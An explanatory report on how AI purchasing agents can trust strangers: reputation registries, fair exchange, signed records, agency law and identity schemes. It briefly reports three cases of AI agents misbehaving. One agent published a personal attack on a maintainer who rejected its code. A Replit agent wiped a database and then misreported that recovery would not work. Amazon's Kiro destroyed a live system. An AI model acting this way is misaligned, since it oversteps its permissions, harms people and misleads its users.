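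**Reviews should reflect real dealings.** On each blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of the reviews came with no evidence of a payment or a task. Because reviewers might have paid without saying so, Xiong and colleagues also checked the payment records on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever sent a payment of the type used by x402, a common payment protocol for agents. The registry does not verify declared payments, so they are weak evidence of a real dealing. On Base, 92.6% of the reviews that declared a payment were flagged, the same share as among those with no evidence of a payment or a task.

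**Manipulation should cost more than it can bring in.** One review costs a fraction of a cent on Base, while the median agent with identifiable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times as much. Few people would cheat for 70 cents, but this gap would matter more if companies began to use such scores for orders of €12,000.

These tests concern the simplest use of the registry, averaging all reviews. The standard warns that such an average is open to Sybil attacks. Its summary function requires the caller to name the reviewers to include, and it leaves more careful scoring to other services. Xiong and colleagues reply that the services meant to assess reviewers do not exist yet. Even if they did, a buyer would still need a reason to trust the reviewers it named or the service that chose them, as Cheng and Friedman's result implies.

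### How reliable the Sybil count is

Every new blockchain address needs some currency to pay transaction fees, so Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by finding the account that first sent currency to each reviewer. They traced these accounts back to their sources, combined the results from the three blockchains, and flagged reviewers who shared a source. They did not count smart contracts as sources because many unrelated people may use the same one.

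The method can flag innocent people. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of customers from one ordinary account, and an employer or sign-up service may fund many users this way. Xiong and colleagues do not estimate how often this happened. The body of the paper calls the groups "candidate" campaigns, which is more cautious than the abstract's statement that these reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior". The percentage for BNB Smart Chain represents only about 45 of 76 reviewers.

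The method can also miss Sybils, because an attacker can fund each address from a different source or through a contract. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 addresses. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 did nothing afterwards.

The behaviour of some flagged groups supports the claim that they coordinated. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common source wrote 21,863 reviews of only 312 agents, about three quarters of all the reviews there. These reviewers are unlikely to have been 20 independent customers.

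It is less clear whether the flagged reviewers meant to deceive anyone, since nearly three quarters of their reviews gave a score of 70, which is not especially favorable. Among agents that also had other reviews, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and by 0.2 on Base. An automated rating service using several addresses might leave a similar pattern. Its ratings could be honest, but the registry would still count one opinion many times.

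### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes. Each would make manipulation harder, but a determined attacker would still have options:

| Proposed change | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|
| Define when an agent counts as live, and hide the others | Run a trivial service for each false agent |
| Give every label a fixed unit and range | Submit the highest score allowed |
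| Use a median or trimmed mean, and limit each reviewer's influence | Write reviews under more names |
| Require a verifiable payment or task for each review | Pay its own agent and lose only the fees |
| Make influence more expensive, through deposits or by weighting reviews by payments | Send larger payments to itself, or mislead whoever judges disputes about deposits |
| Treat reviewers with a common funder or verified identity as one | Use separate funders, or obtain several identities |

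The changes would work better together because an attacker would need many separately funded addresses and would pay fees on every transaction, a much higher barrier than a quarter of a cent. But the last change works reliably only if someone verifies identities, which again requires an authority. Xiong and colleagues shared their findings with the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper in response to its comments, but they have not built or tested the changes.

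By October 2026, agents on blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 registered identities, according to Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*. Their protocol does not try to repair the scores. It limits how much money honest buyers can lose by combining flow through a network with the running total that a shared deposit needs:

1. The designers choose some participants that they assume to be honest, called TrustRoots, and give them links with fixed capacities to other participants.
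2. A new seller pays a non-refundable fee, and a TrustRoot extends the same amount of capacity to it.
3. A payment goes through only if routes from the buyer to the seller have enough free capacity. The protocol reserves this capacity, so nobody else can rely on it at the same time.
4. If the buyer is satisfied, the protocol releases the capacity and adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller, worth the amount of the payment. If the buyer complains, the reserved capacity disappears for good. If the buyer says nothing before a deadline, the protocol releases the capacity without adding a link.

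The money honest buyers have at risk can never exceed the total capacity that honest participants have extended to dishonest ones. In simulated attacks with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within this limit. Approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21.

But the limit can grow. A seller that honestly fills ten €1,000 orders from established buyers gains €10,000 of capacity. It can then take payments up to that amount and deliver nothing. The defrauded buyers would not get their money back, because a complaint destroys capacity but does not reverse the payment.

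AgentValve also lets the buyer alone decide whether the seller cheated, so a malicious buyer can destroy capacity with false complaints. The protocol contains this damage by limiting route length and making buyers earn capacity by paying honest sellers. If routes can have at most four links, attackers can destroy at most €3 of capacity between honest participants for every €1 they pay to honest sellers.

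Zhang and colleagues call such markets permissionless because anyone can join without an operator's approval. Buyers still have to accept the TrustRoots that the designers chose. If the manufacturer and the supplier both joined as newcomers, the supplier would have to pay a €12,000 fee before it could receive the €12,000 order. It could reuse the capacity for later orders. Alternatively, it could pay a smaller fee and build capacity through smaller sales, but the manufacturer needs 400 components now.

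## Exchange, attribution and redress between strangers

The manufacturer needs 400 components now, and the supplier wants €12,000 for them. If the manufacturer pays first, the supplier can keep the money and send nothing, while if the supplier ships first, the manufacturer can keep the parts and not pay. Reputation and deposits make cheating less profitable, but one of them still has to go first.

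### The last message

The problem remains even if both halves of the trade are digital. Suppose the parts are in a public warehouse that hands them to anyone with the right release code. The agents then only have to swap the code for an irrevocable payment. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, list three requirements for a protocol that does this:

- Effectiveness: if both sides follow the protocol, the items match their descriptions and nobody backs out, each side gets the other's item.
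- Termination: a side that follows the protocol eventually learns whether the exchange succeeded.
- Fairness: if somebody cheats or an item does not match, no honest participant gains or loses anything valuable.

In 1980, Even and Yacobi proved that two parties who distrust each other cannot guarantee such an exchange without a trusted third party. Their proof assumes that a guarantee is possible and derives a contradiction. The agents exchange messages in rounds, and in some round *n* the buyer's agent first has enough information to use the release code. The supplier's agent will take part in that round only if it can already collect the payment, because otherwise it would be trusting the buyer to pay. So after round *n* − 1, the supplier can collect the payment but the buyer cannot yet collect the parts. If the supplier stops there, the exchange is unfair, which contradicts the assumption.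 Adding confirmation messages doesn't help, because some message must still be the one that completes the exchange.

Pagnia and Gärtner reached a similar result in 1999 by comparing fair exchange with consensus, the problem of getting several computers to agree on one value. Two computers that could always exchange fairly could also always agree. Each would offer its preferred value for exchange. If the exchange succeeded, both would adopt the first computer's value, and if it failed, a fixed default. But Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had shown in 1985 that no deterministic method guarantees consensus if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash, because the others cannot tell a crashed computer from a slow one.

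Neither fair exchange nor consensus is simply a harder version of the other. Orzan and Torabi Dashti (2008), in *Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus*, considered computers that may crash but have some means of detecting failures. Some kinds of detector make fair exchange possible but not consensus, and others do the opposite. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) found that when participants may be malicious, fair exchange requires an identified party that everyone trusts beforehand, even in a synchronous network, where delays have a known limit.

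The companies can reduce the stakes by trading in 40 lots of ten components, so that whoever goes first risks €300 at a time. But they would have to pay for 40 shipments, and a factory that needs all 400 parts may have little use for 390.

### Third parties that usually stay out of the way

In the simplest solution, both agents send their items to a trustee, which checks them and passes them on. This trustee is a central intermediary in the strict sense, because it sees every deal and can refuse it. It also has to know how to check each item. Pagnia and colleagues warn against letting the parties supply their own checking programs. A dishonest buyer of a design file could write a program that sends the buyer the file and then reports it as unsuitable.

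Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol for exchanging signatures, which needs the third party only if somebody cheats or crashes. If the supplier's signature releases the goods, an exchange of this kind could go as follows:

1. The supplier's agent signs the release and encrypts the signature with the trustee's public key. It sends the result with a proof that the correct signature is inside.
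2. The buyer's agent checks the proof and sends the payment.
3. The supplier's agent sends the unencrypted signature.
4. If the signature does not arrive, the buyer's agent takes the encrypted version and its payment to the trustee. The trustee decrypts the signature for the buyer and makes sure that the supplier gets the money.

If the buyer's agent never answers after step 1, the supplier's agent can ask the trustee to cancel. The trustee must then record the cancellation and refuse any later request to decrypt. Either side can therefore end the exchange without the other's cooperation.

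The supplier sends its signature last because the trustee can reproduce it. If the trustee can cancel the payment, as with some card payments, the buyer can safely pay first. Pagnia and colleagues add that the buyer must not be able to cancel the payment on its own, and that many payments become final after a few weeks.

Nobody contacts the trustee unless someone misbehaves, so the protocol fits reading (b) of "without". It doesn't fit reading (c), because both companies must first accept the same trustee and obtain its key. *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010) considers dividing the trustee's role among several arbiters to avoid depending on one.

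A blockchain can also take this role. If the payment and the title to the goods are both tokens on the same ledger, a single transaction can swap them, and either both transfers happen or neither does. For components in a box, a program on the ledger can hold the €12,000 in escrow until delivery. But the program cannot detect the delivery itself, which is known as the oracle problem. Somebody has to report that the box has arrived, and a carrier who does so may not know what is inside.

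The program also needs a default in case nobody reports anything. If it refunds the buyer after 15 November, a buyer that received the parts can stay silent and get its money back, while if it pays the supplier, a supplier that shipped nothing can stay silent and be paid. One common arrangement releases the money when any two of the buyer, the supplier and an arbitrator sign. Two honest companies never need the arbitrator, and the arbitrator cannot take the money alone, but it can help one company cheat the other.

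The American Arbitration Association points out that Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract", included arbitrators in his 1996 design to resolve disputes over performance. Programs on today's blockchains cannot replace arbitrators, because every computer must get the same result from the same data, which leaves no room for judgement.

### What signed records prove to an outsider

An arbitrator did not see the disputed deal and has to rely on records. Attribution, the fifth property in the ACM post by Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf, depends on records that convince someone who trusts neither side.

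| Record | What an outsider can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Order signed by the buyer's agent | The buyer's key signed these exact terms | Whether the manufacturer authorised the order |
| Acknowledgement signed by the supplier's agent | The supplier's key accepted the same order | Whether the supplier can deliver |
| Payment record from a bank or ledger | The money reached a certain account | What it was for, unless the record refers to the order |
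| Receipt signed by the carrier | The carrier reports handing over a box at a certain time | What was in the box |

These records need signatures. A tag computed with a secret key that both companies share would convince the supplier that the order came from the manufacturer, but it would not convince an arbitrator, because the supplier could have computed the tag itself.

A seller that wants a receipt faces the last-message problem again, because a buyer that already has the goods gains little by signing. A carrier can witness the delivery of a physical package. Pagnia and colleagues note that only the receiver knows when a digital item arrived, so a dishonest buyer can claim that a market report came too late to be useful.

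Each company can also keep a log in which later changes are visible. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry and *H* is a hash function, the company computes

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

Changing entry 40 changes every hash from *h*₄₀ onwards. The company could still rewrite the log and recompute all the hashes without detection, unless somebody else has a copy of an earlier hash. Its agent can provide these copies by including the latest hash in every receipt it signs. A supplier that received *h*₅₀₀₀ in November can detect a change to any of the first 5,000 entries. Numbering the receipts helps reveal omissions, since a supplier holding receipt 214 can show that a log that skips from 213 to 215 is incomplete.

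Two Internet-Drafts submitted to the IETF, both works in progress, propose standard records of this kind. One (2026) builds on signed receipts for decisions about what an agent may access. The other covers AI systems whose failure could cause significant and irreversible harm, and aims to let outsiders check that a log is complete.

Software should write these logs as the agent acts, because an agent's later explanation may be false. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives. When the user asked about recovery, the agent said restoring the earlier version would not work, but the user then recovered the data manually. A log of the agent's commands would show what it deleted without relying on the agent's account.

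### From a key to someone who can answer

Even perfect records may identify only the supplier's key. To recover its money, the manufacturer has to connect that key to a company and find the company in a place where a court or arbitrator has power over it. The company must also be able to pay.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library Matplotlib, had trouble with the first of these steps. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) describes how he rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. Matplotlib requires a human who can demonstrate an understanding of any new code. The agent then published a post attacking his character. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had searched his earlier contributions for material to support an accusation of hypocrisy. Its account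 on the code-hosting site GitHub was still active afterwards, and nobody had claimed responsibility.

The Shamblog reported that the operator later came forward anonymously and called the agent a social experiment. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* adds that, according to the operator, the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. This gave Shambaugh an explanation but no named person to hold responsible, and an anonymous statement is weak evidence of how much the operator knew. A signature on the post would have connected it to the agent's other activity, but not to a named person. A court might have obtained more information from the companies that hosted the agent's accounts, if they had kept useful records.

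In the Undark article, the physician Adam Schiavi proposes that every agent should have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorises its scope and remains answerable for what it does. Public naming would end anonymity for people who have good reasons for it. An identity company could instead keep the name and disclose it only under agreed conditions, which would be less intrusive but would add another party to trust.

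Tools for requesting such evidence are appearing. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that the identity company Proof has launched x401, a protocol that lets an online service ask who authorised an agent's actions. Matplotlib could use a protocol like this before accepting code. It would not have prevented the post targeting Shambaugh, which the agent published on its own blog. He had no chance to accept or refuse the post, so he could not have demanded proof first.

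Finding the operator may not be enough either. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, distinguish an "accountability gap", where nobody can identify a responsible principal, from an "incapacitation gap", where the principal is known but cannot change or stop the system. They compare the incapacitation gap to the case of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency-mixing program. A court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison, but the program kept running on Ethereum. An agent that holds its own funds and runs on computers that no single party controls could also keep running. A court could still order a known operator to pay compensation, if the operator had the money.

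### The Legal Context Protocol

Two reachable companies can still disagree about what their agents agreed. The American Arbitration Association and the software company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) in June 2026 to keep a record of this. Google and IBM are among its founding contributors. The specification, as it stood in May 2026, has four levels:

1. The seller puts a file at a fixed address on its website. The only required entry is a link to its legal terms, according to Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*.
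2. The seller adds a SHA-256 hash of the terms, and the parties attach this hash to their transaction.
3. The buyer's agent signs the hash together with the details of the deal and the time. The seller's receipt contains the same hash.
4. The seller also states how the parties will resolve disputes and under which jurisdiction.

At level 1, the seller could replace the terms after the sale, and the buyer would have only its own copy as evidence. The hash at level 2 shows which document applied, and the signature at level 3 records the buyer's consent. The buyer's company can limit what its agent may sign. The Legal Context Protocol suggests a maximum value for commitments and a threshold above which a person must approve the signature.

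The Legal Context Protocol does not decide disputes itself, but its *Level 4* lists arbitration, mediation, escrow and reputation systems among the options for resolving them. A sample file from the protocol names the association's own commercial arbitration, although any provider can take part. If the manufacturer accepts only arbitration in London and the supplier offers only a court in its own country, their agents cannot make a deal. Companies have a reason to choose arbitration for an international sale because, as the protocol's *Appendix E* explains, countries generally enforce arbitral awards more readily than foreign court judgments.

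The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* says that LCP "does not make an agreement enforceable" and never blocks a transaction, so it would not have stopped the order for unapproved components. The record would support the manufacturer's claim for compensation if the supplier's terms had promised that the part was approved for the destination market. If the supplier had promised only to deliver a certain part number, the record would instead help the supplier show that it had kept its promise.

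### When an unauthorised order binds the principal

A supplier that ships 600 components may learn afterwards that the manufacturer's agent had permission to buy only 400. Under the common law of agency, which applies in the United States, England and many other countries, the manufacturer may still have to pay. A principal, here the manufacturer, is responsible for deals within the actual authority it gave its agent. It is also responsible for deals within the agent's apparent authority, which exists when the principal's own words or actions led the other party to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. The agent's claims alone are not enough to create apparent authority.

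If the buyer's agent were a human employee, the likely results would be:

| Situation | Does the order bind the manufacturer? |
|---|---|
| The agent orders €18,000 of parts, and the credential it presents states a €15,000 limit | No, because the supplier could see the limit |
| The limit appears only in the manufacturer's internal settings, and the credential says that the agent buys parts for the company | Probably, through apparent authority |
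| The manufacturer cancelled the permission this morning, but the supplier has dealt with the agent before and could not have known | Probably, because the earlier impression of authority remains |
| A fraudster uses a key that he has labelled with the manufacturer's name | No, if the manufacturer did nothing to create the impression |
| The manufacturer learns of an unauthorised order by its agent and keeps the goods anyway | Probably, because it has approved the order afterwards (ratification) |

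Legal writers disagree about whether agency law should apply to software. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, says that a computer program cannot be a legal agent. It treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, so the user bears the consequences of a malfunction, much as with any other machine. Chopra and White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that agency law should apply to such programs. A company could then avoid being bound by an order its program placed if the other side had no good reason to think the order was authorised.

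In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most states have adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. This rule does not determine when an agent has exceeded its authority. The Legal Context Protocol's appendix says that no binding precedent establishes whether an agent that buys from a service with published terms has accepted them on its principal's behalf. It also warns suppliers not to assume that a signature resolves every question of authority.

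Courts have usually held companies to what their software did. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the operator of a cryptocurrency platform had broken its contract by cancelling automated trades made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the trading software. This test will be harder to apply to a language model, whose developer and user may never have considered the type of deal it makes.

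In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812 after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Medsker and Virmani report that the airline had called the chatbot a "separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected this argument, but it based its decision on the misleading information, not on apparent authority.

Better proof of delegation could change the outcome of such disputes. Once suppliers can check an agent's spending limit in a second, a court may find it unreasonable for a supplier not to have done so. A manufacturer that puts precise limits in its agent's credentials is also less likely to have to pay for orders outside those limits.

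### How far redress can replace proof

Most trade between strangers goes ahead without proof that every order is legitimate, because buyers and sellers expect to be able to complain afterwards. The American Arbitration Association argues that safeguards should match the stakes, so a two-dollar request to an online service does not need the same infrastructure as a five-million-euro contract. A supplier could skip some checks if redress works well.

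How many checks a party can skip depends on the cost and success rate of claims. Suppose a supplier ships first, and 1% of unknown buyers never pay for their €12,000 order. The average loss is €120 per order. If a claim costs €5,000 and succeeds half the time, it recovers an average of €1,000 after costs, which reduces the average loss only to €110 per order. A check that would catch every fraud is therefore worth up to €110 per order. If online arbitration costs €500 and recovers the money in 90% of cases, the average loss falls to €17, and a check that costs more than that is not worth buying. For an unpaid €30 sample, either kind of claim would cost more than it could recover.

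Good redress would also deter some fraud, but only by operators who expect the victim to find them. A supplier that relies on redress therefore still needs to know who the buyer is, and it must collect the signed order and terms before it ships. It has less need for evidence of which model the buyer uses, because the buyer must pay for the parts whichever model ordered them.

Compensation cannot undo every harm. If a device fails because it contains an unapproved component and injures somebody, the manufacturer can at best recover money from the supplier. Agents can also do a lot of damage before anyone intervenes. Medsker and Virmani report that in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live system instead of repairing a defect, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed the overly broad permissions of the engineer involved. Narrower permissions could have prevented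 the outage, while knowing whom to blame did not shorten it.

Medsker and Virmani think redress worked in the Air Canada case because the harm was discrete, the victim was identifiable, the cause was simple and a competent tribunal was available. An unpaid invoice between two registered companies often meets these conditions. Shambaugh knew which post had harmed him, but he had no named defendant to take to a tribunal.

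## Who still has to be trusted in the schemes being deployed

To claim money back from an agent's operator, a company has to know who the operator is, and several schemes now address this. Web Bot Auth lets websites recognise automated visitors by their signatures. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard Agent Pay extend card payments to agents. DNSid ties each agent to a domain name. Agent Mandate Credentials, which GLEIF has proposed, would show which company officer gave an agent its authority.

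All of these schemes would let the manufacturer and the supplier deal without an earlier relationship, as in reading (a), but each depends on an anchor, a party the supplier has to accept beforehand. The anchor's power depends largely on when the supplier needs it. An anchor that must answer before each order can block the order and learn about it, while one that signed a credential last month can do neither, although it can refuse to renew the credential.

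| Scheme | What a valid check proves | Trust anchor | Consulted at the moment of action? | Who can exclude an agent | What the anchor can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | A key published at a certain web address signed the request | The domain name system and web certificate authorities | At first contact; later checks can use a stored copy of the key | Each website, a company that filters its traffic, or the domain's registrar | Little about the order, though the host of the keys sees who fetches them |
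| Visa and Mastercard | The network has admitted the agent, and a payment credential covers the purchase | The card network | Yes, for each payment | The network, the buyer's bank or the seller | The seller, amount and time of each payment |
| DNSid | Whoever controls a certain domain has accepted responsibility for the agent | The domain name system and web certificate authorities, plus a log for past events | Usually, to check the agent's status | The responsible party, or a registrar or registry that suspends the domain | Lookups of the agent's name |
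| Agent Mandate Credentials (proposed) | A named officer of an identified company gave the agent this mandate | GLEIF | To check for revocation, unless the verifier accepts stored evidence | The company, or an issuer that withdraws the company's credentials | Depends on how verifiers check for revocation |

### Signed web requests

The Internet-Draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out Web Bot Auth. It has been an IETF working group document since 1 September 2026 but is not yet a standard.

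Meunier and Major wanted websites to recognise returning agents without any earlier arrangement. In their scheme, an agent's operator publishes public keys at a web address. The agent signs its requests and includes the address, and the website fetches the keys and checks the signature. Because the address identifies the agent, the operator can replace a key without losing the agent's history. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

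The signature may not even cover the order, because the agent only has to sign the website's name and the address of its own keys. Anyone who sees a request signed this way can attach its signature to a different request to the same website until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Encryption hides the request from most outsiders, but not from a company that handles the website's traffic. The buyer's agent should therefore also sign a hash of its order, or someone could attach its signature to an order for 4,000 components.

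Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. An operator that loses a key can only remove it from the published list, and websites keep accepting the key until their stored copies of the list expire, which takes up to a day in the draft's example. If the list is unreachable, websites must keep their copies, because otherwise a brief outage would cancel all of the operator's keys.

No central authority admits agents to Web Bot Auth, but one could emerge. A website can leave the checking to a company that filters its traffic, such as Cloudflare, where Meunier works. If most suppliers used the same company, that company could shut an agent out of most of the market by blocking it.

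### Card networks

GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) reports that Visa introduced its protocol in October 2025 with partners including Cloudflare, Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe. Visa and Mastercard have both handled agents' payments in production since December 2025.

Visa approves agents and makes their public keys available to merchants, which use them to check signatures much like those in Web Bot Auth. Mastercard registers agents and issues "agentic tokens" that stand in for the card number. It can restrict a token to one agent. When the agent pays, the network matches the token to the card and asks the buyer's bank for approval. A card network is a central intermediary in the strict sense because it sees every payment and can refuse one.

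Merchants accept this arrangement today, partly because the networks also have rules for disputes. It would help less with the purchase, because companies often pay a €12,000 invoice by bank transfer, and approval of a card payment does not show that the component is lawful in the destination market.

The networks may also become harder to avoid. GLEIF cites reports from June 2026 that Stripe, Visa and Mastercard are working on a joint platform for stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency. GLEIF notes that such consolidation reduces fragmentation but raises questions about concentration.

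### Domain names as identities

DNSid comes from Identity Digital, which Cerf joined as an adviser in July 2026. Domain Name Wire (2026) lists David Conrad, a former chief technology officer of ICANN, among the five other advisers. It reports that GoDaddy is also promoting domain names as a way to identify agents. *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) describes the design. The June version is an individual submission to the IETF that no working group has adopted, and it expires on 31 December. The Next Web reports trials with several unnamed cloud companies.

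For the purchase, DNSid would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives its agent a domain name and publishes a short signed record under it.
2. The record names the manufacturer's own domain as the accountable party. It also links to the relevant keys, a page with the agent's current status, and a log.
3. The manufacturer and the agent both sign the first entry in the log, so the manufacturer cannot claim somebody else's agent as its own.
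4. The supplier's agent looks up the record, checks the signatures and the status, and asks the buyer's agent to prove that it holds the right key.

The log is the main addition to ordinary domain records, which show only current information. If the manufacturer sold its domain next year, an arbitrator could still use the log to find out who was responsible for the agent on the day of the order and which key was valid. Anybody can run the log, because its operator cannot forge the manufacturer's signature on an entry, though the operator could still withhold entries.

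Ihsanullah asks whether a system can identify the accountable party without relying on a centralised registry to be honest and available. DNSid spreads this reliance over many organisations but does not remove it, because a domain's registry or registrar can suspend the domain.

The supplier may also not get a company name from DNSid. Ihsanullah deliberately allows pseudonymous domains, so the supplier may need the registrar's help or a legal order to find out who owns one. If the manufacturer uses an agent on somebody else's platform, the platform is the accountable party and the manufacturer may not appear. DNSid does not cover whether the accountable party is trustworthy or legally qualified.

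The design would also benefit its backer. Identity Digital (2026) says it operates the world's largest portfolio of top-level domains, the endings of web addresses. Companies may place all their agents under one existing domain, but Ihsanullah writes that the governance and privacy properties are strongest if each agent has its own. A manufacturer with 1,000 agents would then register 1,000 domains. A company with no domains to sell might weigh the costs differently, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

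### Mandates from company officers

Agent Mandate Credentials come closest to the evidence of authority that the supplier wants. GLEIF's existing credentials identify a company and the people who hold certain roles in it. Under the proposal, the manufacturer's chief financial officer could use such a credential to sign a mandate for the purchasing agent, stating what it may do, with whom, up to what amount and for how long. A payment company would check the whole chain of credentials before carrying out the agent's instruction.

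The manufacturer could issue and cancel these mandates itself, without asking GLEIF each time. GLEIF argues that others could verify the relationships without a third party attesting to them. That is true of the mandate, but the supplier still has to trust GLEIF and its qualified issuers to have connected the first key to the right company. A committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions oversees GLEIF, so it answers to more than its customers.

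The credentials do not exist yet. Their format is undefined, payment companies have no standard way to receive them, and GLEIF has not settled whether an agent could pass its mandate to a sub-agent. It is also unclear who should run the software that decides whether a payment goes ahead. GLEIF lists the buyer's bank, the payment network, an identity network such as its own, a specialised start-up and the buyer itself as candidates, and says each has reasons to want the job. Whoever runs the software can stop payments, regardless of who issued the credentials.

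### What the standards bodies have done

In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a demonstration project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk in November.

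NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August, recommends that companies build on existing standards such as OAuth. It describes consumers' agents as a harder case, because a business has little control over the agents' identities and may mistake an agent for a person if the user has shared a password with it. The supplier similarly has no control over how the manufacturer identifies its agent. NIST plans further posts and publications, so its guidance for agents is still incomplete.

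Web Bot Auth is further along at the IETF than DNSid, which has competitors. One of them, *Agent Identity Registry* (Drake, 2026), proposes a separate identity system for everything from cloud software to robots. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and drafts expire after six months unless updated, so the number of drafts is a poor guide to how many will become standards.

Slides from a March workshop held by the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), contrast agents with telephone numbers, which a few central bodies administered. Work on agent protocols is spread across the IETF, the ITU, the Linux Foundation and private companies. The slides also present DNS-AID, a convention for listing a company's agents under its domain, as solving only a small part of the problem.

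China is setting national standards for how agents connect to each other. Agent Collaboration Protocols, a 2025 design by Chinese researchers, shows one way such a network could work. It includes a registration stage and protocols for finding and working with other agents. Whoever controls registration in such a system can keep an agent out. A foreign supplier would want to know which bodies may register agents, whether foreign companies can enrol, and whether the registry records who looks up whom.

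### How browsers came to trust strangers' websites

People have connected securely to unfamiliar websites since the 1990s. A certificate authority checks that an applicant controls a domain and signs a certificate for its public key. The browser checks the certificate against its built-in list of authorities without having to contact any of them. This scheme satisfies reading (a) and, apart from revocation, reading (b).

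Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which certificate authorities their software accepts. Any accepted authority can normally issue a certificate for any domain, so one careless authority endangers every website. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued more than 500 false certificates, including one used to spy on Google's users in Iran. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

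Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency. An authority submits each certificate to public logs, and some browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises from several logs to include it. Each log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash represents the whole log. To prove that a certificate is among a billion others, the log needs to supply only about 30 hashes (2³⁰ is just over a billion). Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

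Certificate logs helped Google discover in 2015 that Symantec, then a major authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. After further failures came to light, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in 2018. The logs exposed the false certificate only after it had been issued, so the remedy depended on Google having a reason to object and on browser makers having the power to act on the objection.

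A similar log could record which key belongs to which company, so that the manufacturer could detect a false key registered in its name. Spending mandates should not be included, because they would reveal the manufacturer's suppliers and budgets. Agents also have no equivalent of the browser makers, who can reject a certificate authority for most of the world's users at once.

### Why PGP stayed small

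Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon let users verify keys without authorities. Users sign the keys of people they know, and each user decides whose signatures to believe. GnuPG, a widely used successor, by default accepts a key if one fully trusted person or three partly trusted people have signed it.

This "web of trust" reached few people. In 2011, Ulrich, Holz and colleagues examined about 2.7 million published keys. The largest group in which chains of signatures connected every key to every other contained only about 45,000 keys, less than 2% of the total.

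The software was hard to use. In a 1999 experiment by Whitten and Tygar, only four of 12 participants managed to sign and encrypt an email correctly within 90 minutes. Even with better software, users would still have had to meet or call one another to compare keys, and then judge how carefully each contact checked other people's keys. People who signed keys did this work mainly for the benefit of strangers. Website visitors didn't have to do any of it, because browsers came with a list of trusted certificate authorities.

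Nobody could keep false or useless signatures out, either. In 2019, attackers added so many signatures to two well-known developers' keys that some users' software stopped working when it downloaded the keys. GnuPG's developers then changed the program so that, by default, it ignored signatures from public key servers unless the key's owner had made them. This disabled much of the web of trust.

Agents could do the cryptography without mistakes and still need a reason to believe one another. The method could work better among manufacturers that already inspect one another's factories, but a supplier outside that group would still be unknown to them.

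### Many anchors and published lists

An arrangement with many competing issuers falls between a single registry and a web of trust. Verifiers choose which issuers to accept, and outsiders can inspect the issuers' work. If one issuer refuses the buyer, the buyer can try another, but the two companies may have no issuer in common.

Suppose there are *n* issuers, the supplier accepts *a* of them, and the buyer has credentials from *c*. If both choose at random, the probability that at least one matches is

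1 − C(*n* − *a*, *c*) / C(*n*, *c*),

where C(*n*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* issuers from *n*. With 20 issuers, of which the supplier accepts five, a buyer with one credential has a 25% chance. Three credentials raise it to 60%. Websites largely avoid this problem because the main browsers accept many of the same authorities.

The supplier could accept all 20 issuers, but it would then depend on the weakest. If each has a 1% chance per year of issuing a false credential in the manufacturer's name, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one will do so in a given year is about 18%. Requiring credentials from two different issuers reduces this to 1.7%, but every honest buyer then has to pay for two credentials.

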